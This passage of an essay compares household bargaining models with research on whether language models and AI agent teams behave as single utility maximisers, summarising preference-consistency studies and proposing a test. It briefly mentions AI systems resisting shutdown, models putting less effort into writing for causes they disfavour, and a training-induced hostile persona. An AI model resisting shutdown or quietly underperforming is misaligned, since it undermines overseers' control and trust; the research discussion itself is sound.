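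Suppose that on 20 per cent of evenings John and David have a mushroom pizza and are offered only anchovy in its place. On the other 80 per cent they have anchovy and are offered only pepperoni. With their vetoes, they turn down every offer, so they eat mushroom 20 per cent of the time and anchovy 80 per cent. If both gave up their vetoes, they would eat anchovy 20 per cent of the time and pepperoni 80 per cent. John would like that much better, but David would refuse to sign the contract because he would lose most of his anchovy.

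Wentworth and Lorell solve this by adding chance to the contract. In this case John gives up his veto for good, and David draws lots when they sign, with a one in four chance of losing his. On average they still eat anchovy 80 per cent of the time, but pepperoni replaces mushroom the other 20 per cent. Each of them likes pepperoni one unit better than mushroom, so each gains 0.2 on average.

The method works whenever a group prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. The third option becomes more common if one member is more likely to yield and rarer if the other is, so some pair of probabilities leaves it as common as before. When no such trio remains, the options fall into tiers, and the group prefers every option in a higher tier to every option in a lower one. Numbering the tiers from lowest to highest gives a utility function.

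Treating options in the same tier as ties is generous to the claim that the pair become one maximiser. Three times out of four David keeps his veto, and the pair then never swap anchovy for pepperoni or the reverse. If they were really indifferent, they would swap if paid a pound, but David would refuse. Adding pound coins to the options also creates a new trio of options, so the pair have another contract to negotiate.

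The draw also gives one of them a reason to break the contract, as their average utilities show.

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Contract, before the draw | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| After the draw, if David keeps his veto | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| After the draw, if David gives up his veto | 2.6 | 2.2 |

John and David both want to sign the contract before they know whether David will keep his veto. But if David keeps it, John would do better without the contract, and if David loses it, David would do better without the contract. The contract is ex ante efficient only if something holds whoever ends up worse off to it.

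### Gaps in the argument

Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list several problems. One is that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the pizza in front of them when they trade. People who also looked ahead while trading might take a mushroom pizza so they could later trade it to a vegetarian for sausage. The value of a mushroom pizza would then depend on how many vegetarians they expected to meet, and it would fall as time ran out. They would need a contract that adapts to new information, such as a policy for every situation, instead of a fixed ranking of toppings. Looking ahead when signing but not when trading does make sense if something else, such as a designer or evolution, sets the preferences in advance.

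*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues, against Wentworth and Lorell, that foresight can also make the contract unnecessary for a single agent. If the agent knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it can make both swaps. Foresight isn't enough for John and David, because once they have the anchovy, David has no reason of his own to give it up. John would have to trust him to keep a promise to make the second swap.

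Another gap is that John and David may disagree about which offers will come. There may then be no odds for the draw that both find attractive, although they might be able to bet with each other or buy insurance. Bargaining can also break down because many contracts would be better than keeping the vetoes, and each member will favour a different one.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that economists who think real markets have no single utility function should be able to get rich from that insight. If traders are missing out on gains, someone could design a contract that captures those gains and charge a fee. Wentworth and Lorell also question Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown, because they think such preferences would tend to become complete.

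### Side payments

Soares expects competent members to take any gain they can all see, even without a prior agreement like the pizza contract. They would do so by paying each other on the side, as the partners with the peppers could have done. If market rules forbade such payments, capable partners would look for a way round the rules.

The partners would first have to agree on how to split the gain from contracting. Their utility functions have no common scale, so the total to be maximised is undefined until they decide how to compare a unit of her utility with a unit of his. A shared idea of fairness could provide the comparison, such as a deal halfway between the best and the worst that each could hope for. Clever partners would plausibly accept an imperfect standard like this rather than lose the whole gain.

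Cleverness is less useful for reaching deals when the parties have private information. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of a good, and either valuation might be higher, no voluntary procedure can guarantee a trade whenever both could gain, unless someone outside subsidises it. The seller has a reason to ask for more than the good is worth to them, and the buyer to offer less, so they sometimes fail to agree. A superhumanly capable trader would have the same reason to misstate its valuation unless it could prove what the good was worth to it.

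### Why shared beliefs lead to fixed weights

Suppose members can sign any contract and will keep it. A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi describes how the resulting group should rank gambles. Harsanyi assumes that both each member and the group rank gambles by expected utility. He also assumes that if one gamble is at least as good as another for every member, it is at least as good for the group, and better for the group if it is also better for some member. It follows that the group ranks gambles by a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with weights that never change. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof with very little mathematics.

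The main step uses two coin tosses. In the first gamble, the coin decides whether A and B both get a present or neither does. In the second, it decides which of them gets one. Each person has an even chance of a present either way and cares only about their own, so the group must be indifferent between the gambles. If V is the value of an outcome to the group, and no presents counts as zero, then

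½ × V(both) = ½ × V(only A) + ½ × V(only B)

The value of two presents is therefore the sum of their separate values. By a similar step, when only A is affected, the value to the group rises in proportion to A's own utility, and the constant of proportion is A's weight.

Harsanyi assumes that the group already has one ranking of gambles, which is most of what the contracting argument needs to prove. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derives the fixed weights without that assumption. He imagines two players, perhaps two countries or a couple buying a domestic robot, who must agree on a complete plan for a machine that will act for both. If they can draw lots between plans at the start, they can achieve any mixture of two achievable pairs of expected utilities, so every efficient plan maximises some weighted sum of the players' expected utilities. When the players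 share the same beliefs, the machine can use the same weights throughout.

A couple with full commitment behaves like this machine. The contracting argument is therefore right for members who share beliefs, can foresee every situation and can bind themselves, because an efficient plan for such a group also maximises one function.

### Bets between members

When members' beliefs differ, the weights on their utilities have to change. In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from no cake. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27.

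No robot with fixed weights can do this. With equal weights it splits the cake, because two halves give a total of 40 and one whole cake gives 30. If Alice's weight is above two-thirds, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and if her weight is below one-third, Bob gets it. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to one player, but no way of breaking the tie gives both players 27.

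The efficient robot changes the weights according to this rule:

new ratio of weights = old ratio × (probability Alice gave to what happened ÷ probability Bob gave to it)

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the ratio of their weights becomes 9 to 1, so Alice's weight is 0.9. Giving her the whole cake is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 to the robot, compared with 20 for splitting it. Critch describes the arrangement as a bet that the robot settles. Without this shift in weights, the plan would leave out a bet that both players wanted to make.

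The robot follows a single plan but has no fixed ranking of who should get the cake. Critch shows that one can still describe it as a single maximiser that is unsure whether Alice is right about the world and only her wishes count, or Bob is right and only his do. Nobody could ever observe which is true, because the link between being right about sensors and deserving cake is invented. An observer who saw only the cakes would see power shifting between two people and might conclude that they had no contract.

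The result also depends on unusually open negotiations. Alice and Bob must each know what the other believes and have already taken it into account. If Bob has seen the sensors and Alice hasn't, she should revise her beliefs instead of betting against him. Critch notes that players may have reasons to misreport their beliefs or to exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. Efficiency also doesn't determine the starting weights, and even a plan that serves only Alice is efficient.

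### Why members might keep some power

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubts that agents must end up as single maximisers. In his essay *Coalitional agency*, he treats an agent's goals as subagents that bargain with each other, and asks what would make their agreements binding without outside enforcement. A later version of the agent may find an old promise burdensome and think it was a mistake. The earlier version was less capable, so it could not reliably predict whether its successor would comply. Ngo tentatively suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's promises can hardly expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. Many agents might therefore settle on keeping such promises, though he calls the idea speculative.

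A marriage shows why members might prefer an inefficient arrangement. Suppose one spouse manages the money and the other manages the children's education. If they don't consult each other, one may take on a bigger mortgage in the same month that the other picks an expensive school. They could avoid such clashes by putting one spouse in charge of everything, on the understanding that this spouse would give the other's wishes their full agreed weight. That would be efficient if the spouse in charge kept the agreement. But the other spouse would have given up the means to enforce it, so both may sensibly keep some control and accept occasional clashes.

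Two AI systems might avoid the problem by building a successor together and checking that it gives each of them the agreed weight. They would need to determine the successor's goals, which is much harder with a neural network than with a program that has an explicit utility function. Before the weights were set, each system would also have a reason to misrepresent its own goals.

Ngo draws on Scott Garrabrant, who objects to the weighted sum even when members can trust each other. Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom, one of the four conditions behind expected utility. Under this axiom, a group that prefers one option to another should still prefer that option when the same chance of some third outcome is mixed into both. He objects that a couple may care about fairness between them across everything that might have happened.

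Suppose A would like to live in Leeds and B in Bristol. There is an 80 per cent chance that B will get a job in Canada, which would give B a utility of 20 and A a utility of 4. One rule that takes fairness into account multiplies the partners' expected utilities instead of adding them, which favours whoever has less.

| Plan | A expects | B expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | 4 | 8 | 32 |
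| Leeds | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Canada if possible, otherwise Bristol | 4 | 17.6 | 70.4 |
| Canada if possible, otherwise Leeds | 4.4 | 16.6 | 73.0 |

If there is no chance of the job, the couple choose Bristol. If there is a chance, they plan to go to Canada if the job comes through and to Leeds if it doesn't, because the chance of Canada already favours B. This breaks the independence axiom. Someone might try to exploit them by offering Bristol for a small fee after the job falls through, since they would have chosen Bristol if Canada had never come up. The couple refuse because they keep to their plan.

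The couple's choices are compatible with Critch's result if we look at one situation at a time. Each plan is efficient and maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights. A's weight is about 0.67 in the plan for Bristol and about 0.79 in the plan with Leeds in reserve. No single pair of weights explains both choices, because the weights depend on what the couple might have had. Efficiency requires the couple to maximise some weighted sum for each set of prospects, but the weights can differ from one set to another.

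Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that critics of Harsanyi have rejected independence since the 1960s. Some of his defenders reply that moving to Leeds after B had a fair chance of Canada is a different outcome from simply moving to Leeds, so the couple do have one ranking. This keeps the utility function but makes it very hard to test, as happens whenever outcomes may include their own history. A second reply works better. If B can compensate A in cash at a steady rate, the couple should go wherever the total is larger and deal with fairness through the payment. Garrabrant's case is strongest for large choices, such as where to live, for which no affordable payment would make up the loss.

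### Marriage as a test

Spouses have good reasons to sign the kind of contract Wentworth and Lorell describe. A fixed division would protect each spouse against bad luck, and it would let one give up a career or move for the other's job without fearing the consequences. But in most tests that follow couples over time, the weights change. Besides the studies of wages and inheritances in Japan and America, Chiappori and colleagues cite Toriyabe (2025), who rejected full commitment using Japanese pension data, and Blau and Goodstein (2016), who rejected it using American inheritances.

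The spouses' weights could in theory shift because of bets between them. Suppose a wife expected a raise and her husband didn't. Under a contract like the one for Critch's robot, her weight would go up when the raise came, as the wage studies find. But it would then stay at the new level until some later event matched one spouse's predictions better than the other's. In the American data, past shifts in power have very little effect today, so bets could explain some of the movement but not how quickly it fades.

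Lundberg and Pollak (2001), in *Efficiency in Marriage*, explain why a couple might not agree on a plan that would benefit both of them. They consider a couple choosing where to live. Suppose each spouse earns £50,000 and they share the total equally. In another city he would earn £90,000 and she would earn £30,000, so moving would raise their joint income by £20,000. But her say in the household depends partly on her earnings, and both expect that after the move she would get only £42,000 of the £120,000. She therefore prefers to stay. If he could commit to giving her £55,000, he would still have £65,000, and both would want to move.

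He can't make that promise binding. Lundberg and Pollak point out that courts don't enforce contracts about how a couple share resources while they are married. He could transfer assets to her before they left, but most couples don't have enough assets to do this. So they may stay and lose the £20,000, or he may go alone and the marriage may end. Either way, the couple can still divide whatever income they have efficiently. The same difficulty arises when one spouse considers leaving work to raise a child, going back to college or retiring early.

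American law mostly doesn't enforce such bargains during a marriage. In *Enforcing Bargains in an Ongoing Marriage*, Case describes this approach with the legal scholar Saul Levmore's phrase "love it or leave it". This explains why nobody has got rich selling the missing contracts, at least for marriages. A firm could draft one, but it could not get a court to make a husband pay £55,000 a year while the marriage lasted.

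Pollak (2011), in *Comment on Mary Anne Case's Enforcing Bargains in an Ongoing Marriage*, argues that economic models exaggerate the inefficiency that results when the law won't enforce bargains between spouses. Even without a court, spouses may keep a bargain because they would be ashamed to break it, because the other could retaliate, or because people around them would disapprove. A custom in Côte d'Ivoire, for example, reserves yam income for the household, and it survives without legal enforcement.

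One reading of this record is that the contracting argument is wrong about groups. Husbands and wives know each other far better than most traders do, and they have years to work out an agreement. If even they don't settle on fixed weights, a shared interest in doing so is a poor guide to whether a group will adopt them. The American estimates fit this reading because they suggest that couples come close to bargaining afresh as circumstances change, which is more renegotiation than the threat of divorce alone would force.

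On the second reading, the argument holds where members can enforce contracts and share information, and marriages often don't meet those conditions. Differences between households favour this reading. Ivorian families shared men's yam income, which custom protected, more than men's cocoa income, which it didn't. In Japan, power shifted most in marriages that were about to end, where spouses had little future cooperation left to lose. Shared information doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since people in one experiment kept even publicly known windfalls for themselves.

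The second reading is more convincing, but it could be made to fit any couple, since differences in enforcement could explain both weights that moved and weights that didn't. To test it, researchers would have to measure enforcement separately from the weights, for example by comparing similar couples before and after a law made agreements within marriage binding. If weights still followed wages after the law, that would support the first reading. Evidence from couples who can't sign binding contracts doesn't show what they would do if they could.

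Some couples might still decline to sign a binding contract. Chiappori and colleagues observe that limits to commitment stop spouses from exploiting each other and let them leave a bad marriage. In theory, a complete contract would provide for this, with a clause for every way a partner might turn out cruel or idle, or simply change after the wedding. Few couples could write such clauses, and a court would struggle to verify many of the facts. A binding contract without those clauses could be worse for both spouses than one they can renegotiate. Such a couple would accept moving weights in return for protection against events they could not describe in advance.

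## Evidence from AI systems, and how far the comparison holds

Researchers can run a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, thousands of times from the same starting point. This lets them do something close to repeating a family's weekly shopping with a different person in charge, which economists can't do with real households. Most of the researchers' tests so far check whether a language model's choices fit a single ranking, as the unitary model assumes a household's choices do.

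### Fitting one ranking to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The model had to say which it preferred. The researchers asked each question many times and in both orders, then gave every outcome a utility that varies at random around an average:

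probability of choosing x over y = Φ(gap between the average utilities ÷ standard deviation of the gap)

The function Φ turns a gap into a probability. If x is ahead by one standard deviation, the model should choose it 84 per cent of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1 per cent of trios of outcomes, compared with a quarter for random answers. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

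Two features of the design make a single ranking easier to find. First, the models had to choose, so two options they couldn't rank against each other would look like a tie. A committee whose members have vetoes would often prefer to keep what it has, but this test doesn't offer that option. Second, the researchers averaged answers over different framings. If different framings brought out different preferences, the average would hide the difference, much as a survey of British families would if it combined the years before and after child benefit.

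A ranking fitted to one kind of choice may also fail to predict another. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings for seven models in the same way, and the rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the entry written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

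The models could have written better, since their entries were preferred 76.8 per cent of the time when they were urged to try hard. The sponsor also affected their writing, since entries for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries for no stated cause. So the models stated consistent preferences about outcomes, but those stated preferences didn't predict how well they worked to bring the outcomes about.

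Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, which brought the choices closer to a household's real purchases. More capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. Several models also strongly favoured whichever option came first or second, and the researchers adjusted their estimates of preference strength for this.

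The link with capability did not appear in a different test. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. If a model prefers an outcome to an alternative, improving the outcome should not make the model choose it less often. The table shows how many outcomes had a win rate that never fell as the versions became more attractive.

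| Model | Without step-by-step reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model did worse than the middle one. The test is strict, because one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure. Another model, GPT-5.5, helped decide which versions were improvements, so some failures may be disagreements between models about what is better. The test also can't detect incomplete preferences, because a model that stayed at 50 per cent however much the outcome improved would pass.

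Results for narrower subjects are mixed too. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral dilemmas each. Their choices fitted a single ranking of principles in 36 of the 60 cases, but in only 8 did a model follow that ranking at least 90% of the time. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, flats and hotels, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. Their study tested how well models represent a user's tastes, which a model could do badly while having a consistent ranking of its own.

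*Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o discounted future money hyperbolically when choosing between $1,000 now and more later, and that a hyperbolic curve fitted better in larger models. A group whose members differ in patience can produce the same curve even if every member is consistent. But GPT-4o could also have learned this pattern from text written by people, who discount hyperbolically too, so the curve doesn't show that GPT-4o has members.

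### Budgets and bets

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied economists' revealed-preference test to AI. The researchers had GPT-3.5 divide budgets in choices about risk, time, sharing with others, and food. They scored the model with Afriat's efficiency index, which measures how far one must shrink the budgets before contradictions in the choices disappear. The couple who bought more of whichever good was more expensive, spending £100 each week when the other week's basket cost £80, would score 0.8. A chooser whose choices all fit a single ranking scores 1.

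Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people scored in similar experiments. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) also found that GPT and DeepSeek models outperformed people.

These scores are less informative than they look because, as Andrews points out, the 2023 experiment used only two goods and few budgets. Two goods are also too few to test the collective model. The experiment can therefore provide evidence that GPT-3.5 acted on one ranking, but it can't test that explanation against the alternative that two subagents shared control.

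Changes of role and wording matter more than the high average scores suggest. Chen and colleagues found that GPT's consistency scores held up when they gave it an age or gender, but not when they reworded the choices. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which personas such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made models considerably less consistent. Even a model that scored high in every role could rank the same options differently from one role to another. Andrews recommends fixing a role and testing for consistency within it. That is sensible if the aim is a reliable forecaster or shopper, but it rules out a comparison across roles, which would be the counterpart of the comparison that child benefit gave economists.

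In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against models' forecasts about shares. Suppose a model gives a share price a 60 per cent chance of rising and a 50 per cent chance of not rising. A trader can sell it a bet on each outcome, for 60p and 50p, where the winning bet pays £1. The model pays £1.10 and gets back £1 whatever happens, and a set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar found substantial incoherence in the forecasts, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make it ten times worse.

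A model could have inconsistent beliefs about shares and still rank certain outcomes perfectly. Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Chadwick and colleagues that built money pumps against models with cyclic preferences. None of this work measures Pareto efficiency, because measuring it requires knowing who the members are and what they want.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A capable system that pursued the wrong goal would tend to make the same mistake repeatedly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this pattern by splitting a model's errors into two parts:

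error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has a squared error of 4, but all of it is variance because its average answer is right. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

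The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions but less consistent mistakes on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe this last trend as noisy.

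Harder questions take longer, and their difficulty alone could produce more varied mistakes. To check this, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more inconsistent, although about as many were correct. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answers to a question look plausible, which would mean the pattern comes from the questions rather than the models.

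*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that consistency stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments, and that the measure is a poor guide to danger. A model whose rare errors came almost entirely from variance would score as highly incoherent even if it almost always achieved its goal. This is a fair objection to using the measure to predict how superhuman systems will behave. It does less to weaken the finding about long tasks, which doesn't depend on comparing models of different sizes.

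The measure also can't show whether a system has one ranking. A couple might always buy one basket when the mother receives the benefit and another when the father does. Their choices don't vary within either arrangement, but no single ranking explains both baskets. To find such a pattern in a model, researchers would have to vary the circumstances instead of repeating the same prompt.

### A network as a pool of subagents

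Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a way to describe one network as many subagents. A language model works by giving each possible next piece of text a probability. Lee and colleagues treat each subagent as a set of probabilities of this kind, and treat the logarithm of a probability as the subagent's utility. The whole network then combines them as follows:

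log P(o) = β₁ log P₁(o) + β₂ log P₂(o) + … + a constant

Here P(o) is the network's probability of outcome o, P₁ and P₂ are the subagents' probabilities, and the weights β add up to 1. The constant makes the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1.

Suppose a programming assistant can fix bugs, write tests or write a manual. Subagent A favours bugs and subagent B favours the manual.

| | Fix bugs | Write tests | Write a manual |
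|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| A's weight is 0.75 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| B alone | 14% | 29% | 57% |

The weights resemble Pareto weights, but the pool doesn't choose as an efficient household would. With a weight of 0.75 for A, an efficient household would fix bugs every time, because that option has the highest weighted sum of utilities, whereas the pool fixes bugs only 45 per cent of the time.

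Lee and colleagues also ask when every subagent would gain from joining a pool. On their definition, a subagent gains if the pool's behaviour gives it a higher average utility than its own behaviour would. They prove that two subagents with different probabilities can't both gain when there are only two outcomes, but that all members of a pool can gain when there are three or more outcomes. For some sets of subagents, no choice of weights lets every member gain.

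The theory gives a possible reason why training a helpful persona might strengthen a hostile one. If the helpful persona's weight rises but the model's overall behaviour must stay close to what it was, some opposing persona may need more weight to compensate. The proof applies to a pool of weighted personas under stated conditions, and it doesn't establish that a real model contains either persona.

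A good fit to a set of subagents would not show that a system contains them. Lee and colleagues prove that any set of probabilities, provided none is zero, can be split into any number of distinct subagents. Even with several subagents chosen in advance, adding two more can generally make the combination match the original probabilities. To test for subagents, a researcher therefore has to fix their number in advance, as with households, and use the same subagents to explain behaviour in many situations, changing only their weights.

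### A household test for a language model

None of the AI studies described above compares the effects of two influences across several goods, as household economists do to test proportionality. The following test is a new proposal that adapts their method.

The model needs a choice among at least three options, with the task and resources held fixed. The researcher then changes something that might shift the balance between its subagents, such as a persona, a line of the prompt or the person making the request. This plays the part of a distribution factor. If a model with one fixed ranking receives no new information about the options, the change should have no effect. If two fixed subagents share control, it should have this effect on any pair of options:

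change in log odds = (change in A's weight) × (A's log odds − B's log odds)

The last term doesn't depend on what caused the shift, so two different influences should move all the log odds in the same proportions. In the programming example, raising A's weight from 0.5 to 0.75 multiplies the odds of bugs over tests by 1.41, and the odds of tests over the manual by the same amount. If a change of requester doubles the first odds by shifting this weight, it must also double the second. If the second odds halved instead, no shift in weight between those two subagents could explain both changes.

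A change of requester might fail as a distribution factor, because a helpful assistant should take account of who is asking, and its single goal might be to please that person. To reduce this problem, the researcher could tell the model to serve two departments, describe what each needs, and vary only which manager forwards the message. Personas are riskier because an instruction to act as a cautious accountant, for example, could change what the subagents want instead of how much weight each has. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) notes that models may follow personas inconsistently or fall back on stereotypes. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that GPT-4's attitude to losses changed differently when it played someone of a given age than when it advised someone of that age.

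A model with only one ranking could also pass the test. If it becomes more decisive, all its log odds grow by the same percentage, which satisfies proportionality. Unlike a shift in power, however, greater decisiveness can't make the model's second choice its first. The researcher should therefore look for influences that reverse the order of some options and still move the log odds in proportion. As with couples, proportional effects wouldn't show that the subagents avoid waste.

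A stricter version would identify the subagents separately. *It's complicated* (2026) tests whether single people's preferences persist when they form couples. A researcher could similarly give a model one set of aims, then another, then both, and check whether its choices under both could come from the preferences it showed under each set alone. This is easier with models than with people, because economists rarely observe the same person both single and married. The researcher could also easily repeat the experiment at different prices with five or more goods, and so run the price test for two decision makers.

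### What is different about a single model

Training can change every part of a network at once, whereas no one can adjust a husband and wife until their choices agree. A network is therefore more likely to end up with a single preference ranking if developers reward consistency. To encourage consistency, Andrews proposes penalising a model in proportion to how far its choices depart from those of some utility maximiser. He also cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training models to forecast better made their forecasts harder to exploit, even though they weren't trained for consistency. A model could still be consistent within each role but have different preferences from one role to another.

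Hägele and colleagues are more doubtful about training. They argue that systems which optimise one fixed goal are extremely rare among all possible systems, so developers should expect to work hard to produce one. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* replies that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. I agree that rarity alone isn't an obstacle. The result depends on what developers train for, and success at many separate tasks doesn't obviously require one ranking that covers them all.

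A network's parts also can't gain power by threatening to leave, as a spouse can, so the weight each part has in decisions is more likely to stay fixed. But a model that starts each conversation afresh has no memory of earlier bargains unless someone supplies it, so each new prompt could set those weights anew.

The parts of a neural network may not have preferences. Household economists study people, who they have good reason to believe want things, while a part of a network might only detect plural nouns. This weakens the comparison with households without favouring either a single maximiser or a committee. The comparison depends on preferences because the collective model explains a household's inconsistent choices by shifts in power among members who are each consistent. If a network has no such members, its inconsistencies may just be mistakes, which further training might remove without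 any bargaining between parts.

### Teams of agents

A team of AI agents is closer to a household because researchers can count its members and run each one alone. They can also use the simplest household test. Suppose two agents buy services for a joint project, and each controls £50. A researcher could move £10 from one to the other and see whether the team's purchases change. If they do, and the agents have the same information and access to the same sellers, the team doesn't act on one ranking. To test for waste, the researcher could give the agents similar tasks and check whether they move computing time to where it adds most, much as Udry checked how households divided labour and manure between husbands' and wives' plots.

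Copies of one model may share a goal, which is a stronger reason to treat them as a single maximiser than any found in marriage. How far this holds depends on the goal. If two copies both have the goal of finishing a project, they agree on every trade-off, but if each has the goal of finishing its own part first, they are like selfish spouses with identical tastes and may compete for computing time.

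Different models may also have similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities fitted to different models were more alike for larger models. Wang and colleagues found a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models' preferences among types of question, but only about 0.5 to 0.6 for preferences among industries to work in, and some pairs hardly agreed. A team of different models could therefore have conflicting preferences about which work to do.

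Combining several answers makes a team's output more predictable without correcting errors its members share. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same science question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. If every member makes the same mistake, the team will make it more reliably. The researchers add that averaging is often impractical for actions in the world, since an agent usually can't undo one attempt before making the next.

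Software could enforce some promises that spouses can't. For example, a program could hold one agent's payment and release it automatically when another agent delivers its work. This would remove one obstacle to the contracts that would fix the members' weights and turn the team into a single maximiser. But it works only for conditions the program can check, such as whether a file arrived, and not for whether the agent tried its best.

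Agents might also inspect one another, which would make it harder to lie about what they want. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity, and the predictions were better for larger models. But Zhou and Ackerman found that rankings fitted in the same way did not predict how well a model would work to bring about an outcome. An agent that could read such a ranking might know which outcome its partner would choose in a questionnaire, but not whether the partner would honor a promise that was hard to keep.

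How far the comparison holds also depends on who owns the agents. If one company runs the whole team, it can rewrite the agents' instructions, shift their budgets and replace any that won't cooperate. The team may then act on the company's ranking of outcomes, much as the family in Becker's model acts on the ranking of its head. If the agents work for rival companies, each company can withdraw its agents, hide information and demand better terms, so the evidence from couples who can leave is more relevant.
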